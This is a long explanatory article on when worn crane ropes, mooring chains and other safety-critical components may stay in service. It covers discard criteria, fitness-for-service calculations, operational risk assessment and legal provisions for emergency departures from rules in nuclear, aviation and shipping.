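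The rule on strands protects against dangers that a simple strength calculation would miss. Each of the crane rope's six strands contains at most a sixth of its steel, so the calculation might suggest that a rope with one broken strand keeps more than 80 per cent of its strength and that the rule is too strict. But the other strands would no longer share the load evenly, and the broken one could spring out and jam in a sheave. LRM-NDE, a firm that tests ropes magnetically, told the IMCA seminar that losing a strand in a non-rotating rope can upset the balance between its layers until the rope unravels and breaks.

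The same reasoning applies to kinks, crushed sections and a core that has visibly failed. An engineer can allow for a known loss of strength by reducing the load, but can't choose a safe load without knowing how low the strength might be. The crane's rope has none of these defects. Assuming the inspector has not reported it as dangerous, restricted use and a deviation both remain open.

### Restricted use and the US Navy's chain bands

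Reducing the load on a component is straightforward if the rules already provide for it. The US Navy has such a rule for the chains of its permanent ship moorings, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Moorings* (2020), which is still the current edition. The Navy allows full use of a chain until it has worn to 90 per cent of its original bar diameter. Between 90 and 80 per cent it allows only limited use of the mooring, and at 80 per cent it condemns the mooring.

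A link's steel area depends on the square of its diameter, so the loss of steel is larger than these percentages. The figures in the second column are for a link that has worn evenly all round.

| Diameter left | Steel area left | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 81% or more | Full |
| Over 80%, under 90% | Over 64%, under 81% | Limited |
| 80% or less | 64% or less | None |

If strength fell in proportion to cross-sectional area, a chain at the bottom of the full-use band would have lost nearly twice as much strength as API allows. Most of these moorings are in harbours, which may partly explain the difference. In practice chain wears unevenly, and HSE has funded research that includes guidelines on how a mooring chain's minimum breaking load falls as it degrades.

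The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permanent Anchored Moorings, Operations and Maintenance* (2019) describes how divers apply the bands. They clean the ends of a link to bare metal and try to pass a gauge over it. The gauge has one jaw set at 90 per cent of the original diameter and another at 80 per cent. If the 90 per cent jaw does not fit over the link, the link is in the top band. If it fits, the diver tries the 80 per cent jaw. Divers check three joints in each of at least three places on the chain that hangs from a buoy in water less than 90 feet deep.

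The worst reading determines the grade of the whole mooring. A single link below 80 per cent puts the mooring out of use, because every link carries the full load. The wires in a wire rope share the load, so the rope can often work safely with many of them broken.

The Navy has decided in advance that full use of a mooring ends at 90 per cent and all use at 80. It has not set a reduced load for every case between those limits, so an engineer must assess what the mooring can still hold, and some ships may have to go elsewhere. A harbour manager with a worn chain and a ship due tomorrow does not need an exception to moor a smaller ship, and cannot persuade the inspector to accept 78 per cent. Setting the band in advance removes the need for many deviations and leaves less to decide under pressure.

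Some exceptions are still necessary. The Navy fits oversized chain in places that wear quickly, so a chain worn below 80 per cent of its original diameter may still be thick enough for the mooring's rating. Under the 2019 edition, divers measure such chain with calipers so that an engineer can assess whether it may stay. The rule for buoy shackles is stricter. The smallest shackle has a safe working load of 110 tons and may hold a mooring rated at only 25 tons. Because of that margin, inspectors may accept moderate to heavy corrosion on the shackle, but only if it still measures more than 90 per cent of its design size.

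The bands also depend on which links the divers, who do not lift buried chain to inspect it, can reach. Rust or marine growth left on a link can make it measure too thick. The 2019 edition calls for a supervisor to verify readings below 80 per cent but has no similar check for readings that are falsely high.

The U.S. Department of Defense now lists the permanent-moorings document as a Unified Facilities Manual. According to the foreword to the department's *Mooring Hardware Inspection* (2026), such manuals are non-mandatory guidance and only Unified Facilities Criteria are enforceable. *Moorings* belongs to the enforceable series, so the Navy's bands remain binding, but the detailed procedure is now advisory.

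ISO's crane rope standard has no band in which a worn rope may stay in limited use. Once the rope reaches its discard criterion, it has to come off, even if the next load is light. The operator of the invented crane can therefore lighten the load only as a compensating measure within a deviation. It could have set its own band in advance, inside ISO's limit, for example by halving the crane's permitted load and ordering a replacement once any rope reached 80 per cent of the discard criterion. The rope would still have failed inspection at 113 per cent, but a new one might have been on site.

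### API's exception clause

API sets a single 10 per cent limit, allows exceptions, and keeps design calculations out of the inspection. If the inspection included them, an inspector could reject a chain on one drilling rig and pass the same chain on another rig in calmer water.

An owner may apply for an exception when the separate design check shows that the component is significantly over-designed and can tolerate much more damage than the limit allows. API does not define the "appropriate authority" that decides on the request, so someone has to decide who that is before the procedure can work.

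API's two examples show different ways to support a request. In the first, the owner of the chain with loose studs had break tests on chain from the bad stretch and a fatigue calculation that allowed for the extra stress where a loose stud bears on the link. With these, the owner could show that the chain was still strong enough and likely to stay so.

In the second, where the component had lost 15 per cent of its strength, API does not record whether the design check used the original or the reduced strength. If it used the original strength, the damaged component has 1.7 times the required factor of safety (2.0 × 0.85). If it used the reduced strength, the damaged component has 2.0 times the requirement and had 2.35 times when new (2.0 ÷ 0.85). The component passes either way, but by the same arithmetic it would also have passed after losing half its strength, and few engineers would be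 happy with that. A component in that state is probably deteriorating fast, and the calculation does not take the rate of deterioration into account.

The first example is the better model for that reason. It includes a direct measurement of strength and an estimate of how the damage will develop. API mentions only the factors of safety for the second example. Those may have been enough for a short operation in mild conditions, but they would be weak justification for leaving the component in place for years.

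### Remaining strength on the last lift

The reasoning behind both examples is often called a fitness-for-service assessment. It evaluates whether a damaged component can do one particular job, given its measured condition and the actual load, whereas general discard criteria have to cover every job the component might do.

Assume that the crane's rope had a strength of 1,000 kN when new, that the required factor of safety is 5, and that the last lift will put a tension of 120 kN in the rope. With a new rope the factor would be 1,000 ÷ 120, or 8.3. If the rope has lost 20 per cent of its strength, the factor is 800 ÷ 120, or 6.7. The greatest loss that still meets the requirement is:

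1 − (5 × 120 ÷ 1,000) = 0.40, or 40 per cent

The rope can lose this much strength only because the last lift is light. At a factor of 5, the new rope could have carried 200 kN, and a final lift at that load would leave no room for any loss. This lift needs 60 per cent of that, so the operator can argue, like the owner in API's second example, that it is giving up only strength above the required factor.

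The result is also sensitive to the load. The last column shows the same rope at a tension of 150 kN, which it could reach if the load is heavier than documented or the driver starts the lift with a jerk.

| Strength lost | Factor at 120 kN | Factor at 150 kN |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The permissible loss drops from 40 to 25 per cent at 150 kN, so the weight of the load needs checking as carefully as the rope.

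At the IMCA seminar, SBM described a crane rated for 5 tonnes that lifted a cargo unit weighing 5.8 tonnes. A sheave collapsed, the rope broke and the load fell into the sea. The rope was 26 months old, and its broken wires were within ISO's limits. An overload of 16 per cent would not normally break a rope with a factor of safety anywhere near 5. Either the rope was much weaker than it looked, or the collapsing sheave and the shock put far more than 5.8 tonnes on it.

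### Showing that the loss is below 40 per cent

The visible damage to the crane's rope suggests a loss of strength much smaller than 40 per cent. The area of the circle enclosing the rope has shrunk by about 13 per cent, and 1.4 per cent of the wires in the outer strands are broken. If both are counted in full as lost strength, the total loss is a little under 15 per cent and the factor of safety is still about 7.

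That is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that the inside of the rope is sound. LRM-NDE described a crane rope that had only five broken wires when it failed, after severe internal corrosion had reduced the tensile strength of its core wire by 80 per cent. SBM described a crane rated for 3,993 tonnes that dropped a 3,600-tonne module on the seabed. Investigators found internal corrosion that nobody had known about. Nobody has yet established why the invented crane's rope has become thinner, and a failing core is one possible cause.

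A magnetic test is the obvious next step because it can find internal breaks and estimate lost steel without damaging the rope, but it works less well on badly damaged rope. Stuttgart University showed the seminar a discarded rope on which the test could pick out most breaks in a moderately damaged section but could not separate those in the worst section. The researchers therefore could not determine the loss of steel or the remaining load capacity. A clear trace would give the crane's operator useful evidence, but if the breaks can't be separated, that would be a good reason to withdraw the rope.

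The test also measures steel area, not strength. The stored samples that Heerema broke had lost about a fifth of their strength in two years without being used, so the test would presumably have shown nothing wrong. The result also depends on the person reading the trace. A panel of suppliers told the seminar that specialists can be certified under a general ISO scheme, but that no rules specific to offshore cranes define who is competent to do the test.

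Breaking a sample measures strength directly, but the sample has to come from the worst part. API's engineers took theirs from the worst part of the chain. Doing that on the crane would destroy the part of the rope that the lift needs. If there is rope to spare, a sample might be cut from the end, but according to IMCA's 2008 guidance, the end is not necessarily the weakest part. Even if the end kept 95 per cent of its strength, the damaged stretch could have kept much less.

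Test results from earlier ropes may be more useful. Heerema does not use magnetic testing, but it carries out breaking tests every year and takes discarded ropes apart to examine the most heavily used sections. Suppose the crane's operator had tested several ropes from the same crane to breaking point after they reached similar ratings, and the weakest had kept 80 per cent of its strength. That would be good evidence about this rope if the damage had the same cause. Results from ropes in better condition would be weaker evidence. Boskalis, another offshore contractor, reported that its tests of damaged rope showed a rapid decline in strength and concluded that keeping to the discard criteria was essential.

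The operator might also suggest a trial lift. A successful lift at 150 kN would show only that the rope could hold 150 kN once. To show that it can still hold 600 kN, the crew would have to load it to three times the 200 kN that the crane can normally put on it, which could wreck the crane.

ISO's standard is little help with any of this. The supplier panel said that customers often ask about breaking loads, which the standard does not cover, and that guidance would be useful. So an engineer has to make the estimate case by case. For the invented rope, a clear magnetic trace over the whole working length, together with test results from similar retired ropes, would make a loss of more than 40 per cent very unlikely. With neither, the operator has only the first guess of 15 per cent, which assumes the core is sound.

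### Why strength does not settle fatigue

A factor of safety describes what a rope can hold at one moment. Fatigue depends on how many more times the rope will bend and under what load, so a rope can pass the strength calculation today and fail it after another month of work. TechnipFMC, an offshore engineering company, told the seminar that when engineers ask whether a rope can do something, the answer is yes nine times out of ten, and that it then asks them how long they want the rope to last.

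Fatigue is a weaker reason to refuse a deviation for a single lift than for a longer period of use, because each part of the rope will bend over the sheaves only a few more times after thousands of earlier bends. Every wave changes the load on a mooring chain, so the fatigue analysis mattered much more in API's first example.

How quickly the damage is growing still matters. LRM-NDE told the seminar that broken wires increase noticeably throughout the life of a rope made with ordinary round wires. Ropes with compacted strands, which the maker has squeezed to give a smoother surface, can show no damage for a long time and then break up quickly. Corrosion or wear can halve the number of bends a rope survives. The firm also described a crane rope that passed visual and magnetic inspection after 24 months but had deteriorated rapidly along its first 160 metres when the firm retested it a year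 later. LRM-NDE sells magnetic tests and so benefits from frequent testing, but the example is a fair reason not to rely on an old result.

The operator should look at the crane's earlier inspection records. Three wire breaks that appeared over two years are less worrying than three that appeared since last week. If the records are missing, the engineer has to assume the damage may be recent.

"One lift" also needs a definition, because a rehearsal, an aborted attempt and the return of the empty hook all bend the rope. The rope maker Bridon-Bekaert said that on cranes with a moving boom, raising the boom from its rest to full height and lowering it again wears the boom's rope as much as a heavy lift. A deviation based on the rope bending only a few times should count all of these movements. If the job turns out to need a second lift, the engineer has to repeat the assessment.

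## Assessing the risk of continued use

Even a good estimate of the rope's strength could be wrong, so before deciding whether to make the last lift, the operator also has to work out what would happen if the rope broke, who would be underneath, and whether there is another way to move the load. Offshore oil and gas companies do this through an operational risk assessment (ORA).

NOPSEMA's August 2025 guidance describes the method in text adapted, with permission, from OEUK's *Guidance on the Conduct and Management of Operational Risk Assessment* (January 2012). OEUK, the British industry's trade association, was then called Oil & Gas UK. WorkSafe Western Australia, the state's safety regulator, gives nearly the same steps in much the same words in *Risk assessment and management including operational risk assessment* (2024). Agreement between the three documents is therefore not independent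 evidence that the method works.

NOPSEMA's guidance covers equipment whose failure could contribute to an accident that kills several people. Suppose the invented crane stands on an offshore platform and hoists on a single line of rope, so the 120 kN of the last lift is a load of about 12 tonnes. The load is a container that must be moved to another deck before the platform can restart production. Two riggers normally walk beside it, and its route passes over gas pipes. A new rope is on order but won't arrive for three weeks. If the rope broke, the container could kill both riggers or start a fire. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for its offshore inspectors, lists objects dropped by cranes as one cause of oil and gas releases.

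### The first response

The installation manager, who can stop work before any assessment, has to decide whether anything must stop now. If the company already has a rule for this failure, the manager applies it. Otherwise NOPSEMA suggests a checklist of questions:

- What is the equipment for, and when would people need it?
- What would the damage do in those circumstances, and how could the crew make them less likely?
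- What could replace the lost function, and how well would it work when people most needed it?
- Are these measures enough, and for how long?

Of these questions, managers are probably most likely to be too optimistic about how well a replacement would work. A portable fire pump that runs well in a drill may be useless if a fire cuts off access to the deck it stands on. If the manager can't answer the questions with confidence, NOPSEMA wants the work to stop until a fuller assessment is done, and continuing in the meantime requires written reasons.

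The crane is already idle, so this step is easy. The manager has it locked, tells both shifts, and checks whether anything else on the platform depends on it.

### The team and the description of the damage

NOPSEMA wants the team to include onshore specialists, such as the technical authority, and the offshore workers who would face the danger. For the crane, that means the lifting engineer, the inspector, the specialist who reads the magnetic trace, the driver, a rigger and someone who knows the gas pipes. WorkSafe Western Australia tells operators to judge contributions by technical and working knowledge, not seniority. The driver may be the only person who knows that the hoist jerks when it starts, which could raise the tension to 150 kN.

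People seldom take part in an ORA, so some will need a refresher. NOPSEMA also wants the leader to remind anyone used to assessing everyday jobs that an ORA concerns major accidents. For example, a rigger who usually assesses the risk of trapped fingers might now have to assess the risk of a container going through the deck.

The team then describes the damage in enough detail for an engineer onshore to understand it. For a worn hoist rope, the description would state that the rope failed inspection at 113 per cent for diameter loss and broken wires combined, that both kinds of damage are in the same place, halfway along the working length, and that nobody knows why the rope has become thinner. It would also name the accidents that could follow.

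Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) warns against relying on generic data for equipment with known problems. A general failure rate for crane ropes would mostly describe ropes that had passed inspection, so it would understate the risk of using a rope that had failed inspection.

The rule against justifying a decision already taken is hard to follow if a manager has promised a restart date. One safeguard is to write down, before the magnetic test, which results would end the request. A team that decides this after seeing the trace will find it easier to accept a poor result.

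### Consequence and likelihood before any precautions

The team next estimates how bad the accident could be and how likely it is, assuming no extra precautions. For the crane, the accident would kill two riggers and might start a gas fire that spreads to the rest of the platform.

Likelihood is harder to estimate. WorkSafe Western Australia wants teams to base it on the hazard rather than the reliability of the controls, because a team that assumes a control works may rate the danger too low. So the crane's team can't take the overload cut-out into account yet. The regulator also warns that estimates for very rare events can be unreliable. If the magnetic trace is clear and tests on similar retired ropes came out well, the team could reasonably call a break unlikely.

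NOPSEMA does not accept the low likelihood of an event as grounds for continued operation unless effective compensating measures are in place. Much safety-critical equipment protects against rare events, so a team could make the low-likelihood argument almost every time. For example, a platform will probably not need its fire pump in any given week because fires are rare, and by that reasoning it could run without one for years.

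### Choosing compensating measures

NOPSEMA sets a strict order of preference for compensating measures. Shutting down the affected equipment comes first because it removes the danger. An engineered substitute or addition comes second, and a procedural limit, such as a ban on certain work nearby, comes third. Having a person watch or act in place of the equipment comes last, since people fail more often than automatic systems and can become overloaded in an emergency.

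The team must record why it rejected any stronger measure. For the crane, the record might look like this:

| Type of measure | Option | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Wait for the new rope | Rejected: three weeks' lost production for little extra protection, given the measures below |
| Shutdown | Empty the gas pipes under the route | Adopted: production has already stopped |
| Engineered substitute | Use the other crane | Rejected: it cannot reach the lower deck |
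| Engineered substitute | Move the container on rollers and jacks | Rejected: it would put workers beside a 12-tonne load on a ramp |
| Engineered addition | Set the overload cut-out to 130 kN | Adopted |
| Procedural limit | Keep everyone out of the area where the load could fall | Adopted: riggers can guide it with long lines from outside |
| Procedural limit | Lift in daylight, with gusts below 8 metres per second | Adopted |
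| Human watching | Post a lookout at the drum | Adopted, but only as an extra |

The lookout comes last because a rope may break with little warning. By the time somebody has seen a wire spring out and radioed the driver, the load could have fallen to the deck. The cut-out has limits too, since a sudden jerk may be over before the motor stops.

The entry on rollers involves what Oil & Gas UK calls risk transfer, in which an option can look safer because the assessment leaves out the people to whom it has moved the danger. The danger of changing the rope is different, because riggers will have to change it anyway.

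According to HSE (2025), an operator must adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. The crane's team therefore can't stop at the first measure that brings the rating down to medium. If the exclusion zone delays the work by an hour and the wind limit delays it by a day, the team will probably have to adopt both.

The team also adds an inspection on the morning of the lift. The competent person recounts the broken wires and remeasures the diameter at the worst place. The lift is cancelled if there is a fourth broken wire or any further loss of diameter. This inspection tests the assumption that the damage is not growing quickly, but it does not strengthen the rope.

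*Revealing weak signals of potential major accidents in the North Sea* (Jamieson and Yasinskiy, 2023) reviewed 147 letters that HSE had sent to 56 offshore companies after inspections. One recurring finding was that companies had not put in place the measures their own ORAs had identified. The slides give no count for this finding, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. NOPSEMA wants teams to check that each measure is available and reliable, which for the crane means testing the cut-out and walking round the exclusion zone before anyone starts the hoist.

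### The remaining risk and the decision

The team now rates each danger again, allowing for the measures. NOPSEMA warns that a lower rating does not by itself make the proposal acceptable. Almost any precaution lowers the risk somewhat, so posting a lookout could be enough to lower the rating. The team has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether any further reasonable step would reduce it.

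Oil & Gas UK rejects "reverse ALARP" arguments, in which a company claims that restoring a protection would cost far more than the benefit, perhaps because the equipment has little life left. The operator will be tempted to make this kind of argument by saying that a new rope isn't worth the money for one lift. But if a protection was good practice when the company installed it, repairing it is good practice now.

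An operator can still justify a deviation from this in two ways. First, it can show that it still intends to restore the component. The crane's new rope is on order, and the old one will come off straight after the lift. An operator that planned to scrap the crane instead could not make this argument. Second, Oil & Gas UK accepts either good practice or an equivalent measure, so the team has to show that its precautions together protect people about as well as a sound rope would.

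In this version of the case, the team could probably recommend the lift, because people would be reasonably safe even if its estimate of the rope's strength were badly wrong. With the pipes empty and nobody in the area, a dropped container would wreck some equipment and perhaps the deck, but should not hurt anyone.

### When the answer is to stop

Suppose instead that the magnetic trace is unreadable at the worst part of the rope, as can happen when the damage is severe. The crew can't empty the gas pipes under the route, because those pipes also feed the generators that power the platform's lights, alarms and pumps.

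The team can clear the riggers from the area, lower the cut-out and wait for calm weather. These measures might reduce the risk rating from high to medium, but nobody can show that the rope still meets the required factor of safety. If it breaks, the container could still start a gas fire and endanger everyone on board. Clearing the area does little to protect people in the living quarters, so the precautions are not as safe as using a sound rope.

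The lift should therefore wait three weeks for the new rope, despite the lost production. Similarly, HSE's guide for inspectors says that a company must not make any change to plant if it finds the risks intolerable and cannot reduce them.

Less dramatic facts could also change the decision. Even with a clear trace and empty pipes, the team would struggle to justify rejecting the first option in its table if the new rope were due in two days.

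### What ratings and numbers can add

Teams usually rate the risk as high, medium or low using a risk matrix, a grid of consequence against likelihood. This is quick, and workers who know the site can take part. But HSE's guide warns that risk assessments can become "mechanistic and superficial", and the matrix itself has faults.

A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating. If the lowest likelihood band covers anything rarer than 1 in 100, a rope that would break once in 1,000 lifts gets the same rating as one that would break once in 100,000.

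A risk matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills are rated negligible in severity, so their overall risk is medium while that of the weekly spill is high. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the weekly spill.

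An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, lists centring bias, a tendency to choose the middle categories, among the known faults of risk ratings. These errors matter because companies use the rating to decide whether to shut down, how senior the approver must be and how soon to review the deviation. If a team rates a rope's risk too low, the request may go to someone too junior to refuse it.

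The usual matrix also hides how unsure the assessor is. *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, by Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, compares it with a version that shows this uncertainty by drawing each risk as an area instead of a point. Before the magnetic test, the crane's area would stretch across most of the likelihood scale, which would be more informative than a single "medium".

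Numbers can help in choosing between measures even when nobody knows the chance of a break. Suppose a falling container would kill anyone beneath it. Without an exclusion zone, both riggers are under the container for the whole lift. With the zone, there is a 1 in 50 chance that one person has strayed in. The last two columns give the expected number of deaths per lift.

| Chance that the rope breaks | Both riggers underneath | With an exclusion zone |
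|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |

The exclusion zone cuts the risk a hundredfold in both rows, so the team can be confident it is worth having. The same figures are much less help in deciding whether the lift is safe enough. Oil & Gas UK cites a suggested upper limit of 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker's risk of death. A rigger under the load would reach the whole year's limit in one lift on the first row's figures, but only 1 per cent of it on the second's. Oil & Gas UK wants the margin below the limit to be significantly greater than the uncertainty, which is impossible here without better evidence about the rope.

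Putting a price on the risk can be misleading. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the expected loss is only £4,000 even in the first row, with both riggers underneath. Three weeks of lost production would cost far more, so this calculation would favour lifting over waiting for almost any rope that was not about to break. This is a good reason not to let cost-benefit analysis override the discard criteria. The calculation also assumes that the operator must either lift over the riggers or wait, when it could clear the area for almost nothing.

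NOPSEMA's *Risk assessment* (2020) suggests starting with simple techniques and using detailed ones where the risk or uncertainty is high. For the crane, another day on the magnetic trace would probably be more useful than a day refining a probability.

### Combined risk

Two deviations that each look reasonable can be dangerous together when each relies on the other failed component. Suppose one of the platform's fire pumps has also failed its test. The team assessing the pump allows production to restart because the crane can lower a portable pump into place within an hour. In the version of the crane case with live gas pipes, a careless team allows the lift because it assumes the fire pumps could control any fire.

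Each assessment relies on equipment that the other found to be impaired. If the rope breaks and the container starts a fire, the platform is short of fire water and the crane can't bring the portable pump. Rating both risks as low and adding them together would miss this, because the same accident causes the fire and removes the backup.

A team assessing the risk of continued use needs to see the other current assessments, along with temporary repairs and overdue maintenance. It should also check whether several assessments rely on the same people. For example, the person watching the crane's drum may also be assigned, under another deviation, to watch a faulty gas detector.

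NOPSEMA wants companies to track how many ORAs are in force on each platform. A rising number suggests the plant is deteriorating or repairs are slow, but the number is a poor measure of risk because one failed fire pump may matter more than five minor faults. Jamieson and Yasinskiy found that some companies had no criteria for when to assess combined risk or who should do it.

### Writing the rules before the failure

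Operators can do much of this work before anything breaks. NOPSEMA recommends, but does not require, that they decide in advance how to respond to foreseeable failures, such as a fire pump that won't start or a lifeboat that nobody can launch. Competent people can then think the problem through while the platform is still running, and the company has time to buy or build any substitute it needs. If the safety case already includes the plan, the operator may also avoid having to shut down while it prepares a revision for the regulator.

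The crane's operator could have written rules like these a year earlier:

- The crane stops when its hoist rope fails inspection.
- If a new rope can arrive within a week, the crane waits for it.
- Otherwise, the technical authority may consider one lift, at no more than 70 per cent of the crane's rated load.
- Nobody may be under the route, and any gas pipes beneath it must be empty.
- A magnetic trace must cover the whole working length, and an unclear trace ends the request.

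In the version with the unreadable trace, the team could have settled the matter under the last rule without a meeting. In the other version, the team would still need to do an operational risk assessment (ORA), because a plan made a year ago couldn't include yesterday's fire pump failure. NOPSEMA requires operators to reassess combined risk whenever they put such a plan into effect.

Hopkins argues in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* that risk management gives very little guidance to the people who make the final decision on site, and that companies should turn it into rules for them where possible. An installation manager can apply a rule such as "reject the request if the trace is unclear" much more easily than the instruction to "keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable".

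Rules can't cover everything. Hayes (2012), in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, studied operational managers at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air navigation service. Because of preset limits, they often didn't have to weigh safety against production. When something abnormal happened, experienced managers drew their own "line in the sand" based on which protections were still working, instead of calculating the risk from first principles. Hayes suggests making this a formal procedure so that others can check the decisions. The crane's manager might decide before the lift that if the cut-out fails its test or the driver loses radio contact, the crew will not start or, if the lift is already under way, will put the container down at the nearest clear spot.

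The case for setting rules in advance seems strong to the extent that people follow them. Jamieson and Yasinskiy found that some companies had not assessed damaged safety-critical equipment even though their own procedures required it, and that others had not formally trained staff in the procedure.

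## Using a failed component in an emergency

An ordinary operational risk assessment (ORA) can usually treat stopping as the safe choice. In an emergency, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing, so the risk of using the failed component has to be compared with the risk of doing without it. Someone facing a fire should use an out-of-date extinguisher if there is no other, even though it should not be kept in service for another year. There is also little time to decide, and the decision falls to whoever is present, such as a ship's master or a control-room operator.

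### What counts as an emergency

In an emergency, life or the installation is in immediate danger, and serious harm could occur before anyone could finish the ordinary assessment. Schedule or budget pressure alone does not create an emergency. The crane's last lift is urgent only because of lost production, but it would be an emergency if the container were already hanging over the deck in a rising wind.

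Under US nuclear licensing rules, an "emergency situation" can exist even when nobody is in danger. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) explains that one exists when a delay in amending a plant's licence would shut the plant down, reduce its output or keep it from restarting. The NRC may then amend the licence without giving the public prior notice, provided the change involves no significant hazard.

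A much stricter test applies when a nuclear plant's staff want to depart from the licence without asking the NRC. Section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations allows this only if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action allowed by the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". The operator can't ignore an obvious alternative, but doesn't have to prove that none exists, which could take days.

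### A mooring line in a storm

Suppose a ship is at berth when a storm turns out much stronger than forecast. The crew has already put out every sound line, including the spares, and no tug can reach the ship for two hours. The only other line on board has a strength of about 70 per cent of the ship design minimum breaking load. The crew had taken it out of use because INTERTANKO tells operators to retire a line at 75 per cent.

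The master guesses that the ship has a 10 per cent chance of breaking away without this line and a 3 per cent chance with it. But a rope that breaks under load can whip back across the deck, which sailors call snap-back. Using the old line adds a 1 per cent chance that snap-back will injure someone.

The line therefore prevents seven breakaways in 100 such storms and causes one injury. Whether using it is worthwhile depends on what happens when a ship breaks away. The ship might drift harmlessly onto mud or hit another ship. The table shows the expected number of injuries in 100 storms, assuming that each accident injures at most one person. The last column assumes that clearing the deck cuts the chance of a snap-back injury from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Some risk remains because the crew has to handle the line before moving away.

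| Chance that a breakaway injures someone | Without the old line | With it, crew on deck | With it, deck clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

With the crew on deck, using the line reduces injuries only if more than one breakaway in seven would hurt someone (0.01 ÷ 0.07), and the master has no good way of knowing whether that is true. With the deck clear, the threshold falls to one in 70, so the line is worth using on almost any reasonable guess about how often breakaways hurt people. People on the quay have to move away too, because the line can whip back ashore.

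The table counts only injuries. The risk of wrecking the ship or spilling its cargo is a further reason to use the line.

The result also depends on the line having 70 per cent of the required strength, which nobody can have measured because the usual test would have broken the line. The rope on *Zarga* failed at less than a fifth of its rated load. If this line is nearly as weak, using it might reduce the chance of a breakaway only from 10 to 9 per cent, and it might have a 5 per cent chance of injuring someone, or 0.5 per cent with the deck clear. If one breakaway in five injures someone, using the line with the deck clear would lead to 2.3 injuries in 100 storms, against 2.0 without it, so the master should not use it.

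A quick look at the line is therefore worth the time, even in a storm. INTERTANKO wants the crew to inspect the working length before every use anyway. By torchlight, the crew could easily see severe abrasion like that on *Dart 8*, but not damage beneath a rope's jacket. The master should also consider running the engines or dropping an anchor, which might hold the ship without the old line. If a tug becomes available sooner than expected, the crew may need the line for only a few minutes.

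Once the storm passes, the crew should withdraw the line. In calm weather, the chance of breaking away might be only 1 in 10,000 with the sound lines alone, so the old line can reduce the risk very little. It could still snap, and the storm may have weakened it further. There is also time to order a replacement. If the company wants to keep using the old line, it should have to apply for a deviation through the ordinary process.

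The line may well have held all night, but that is weak evidence that it is better than the records indicated, for the same reason that a trial lift is weak evidence of a crane rope's condition. The crew should mark the line as scrap or send it ashore so that nobody counts it as a spare before the next storm.

### How the law gives people this power

Legal texts differ in how much they let the person on the spot decide. The table compares five provisions. Two of them require the regulator's consent, so they are of little use when there are only minutes to act. SOLAS is the international convention on safety at sea, and the FAA is the US aviation regulator.

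| Provision | When it applies | Who decides | Report afterwards | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants: 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | The public needs immediate protection and no adequate permitted action is apparent | At least a licensed senior operator, before the action | To the NRC within an hour, then updates | No set time; when the departure is no longer immediately needed |
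| Pilots: 14 CFR 91.3 | An in-flight emergency needs immediate action | The pilot in command | In writing, if the FAA asks | No set time; when the emergency no longer requires it |
| Ships' masters: SOLAS V/34-1 | The master judges a decision necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment | The master | None in this regulation | It is permanent |
| Special flight permits: 14 CFR 21.197 | An aircraft below standard can still fly safely, for a listed purpose | The FAA | None in this rule | Usually after the permitted flight |
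| NRC notices of enforcement discretion | An unexpected breach leaves no time to amend the licence, and obeying it could do harm or bring no safety benefit | An NRC regional administrator, with headquarters' agreement | A written request within two working days | When the NRC's time limit expires, or earlier if the NRC ends it |

**Nuclear operators.** Before the NRC adopted its emergency rule in 1983, its regulations allowed no departure from a licence. In proposing the change, NRC (1982) gave an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators there needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen pressure to push water into the reactor, to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the plant's technical specifications prohibited isolating the tanks. The NRC also pointed out that a routine test could fall due during an emergency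 and distract the crew or take equipment out of use.

A review group had recommended that the most senior company and NRC staff available should both agree to any departure. The NRC decided not to require its own staff to agree, arguing that such a requirement would amount to an irregular licence amendment and would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator. The NRC staff on site might also be unqualified to judge. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to make the decision because ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications. This is a good argument, since someone who knows why a limit exists can better recognise when it does not suit the situation.

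The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft restating the agency's 1983 position, explains that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. These managers need not hold an operator's licence or get a licensed operator to agree. This weakens the safeguard, because a plant manager may know less about the limit than the operator who would otherwise decide.

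The company must report the departure to the NRC within an hour, under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. While the event continues, it must also report how well its protective measures are working and any plant behavior that the staff don't understand. The NRC can then question a poor decision while there may still be time to correct it.

In March 2026, the NRC affirmed Part 53, an optional new set of reactor licensing rules (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Part 53 keeps both the emergency power and the need for prior approval (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*), as well as the one-hour report (eCFR).

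The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows a pilot in an emergency to depart from any of the general flight rules without approval, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". If smoke fills the cabin, for example, the pilot may dive through another aircraft's altitude to land, but may not ignore unrelated rules. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new one. Controllers need to know at once because other aircraft may be in the way, but a written report can come later.

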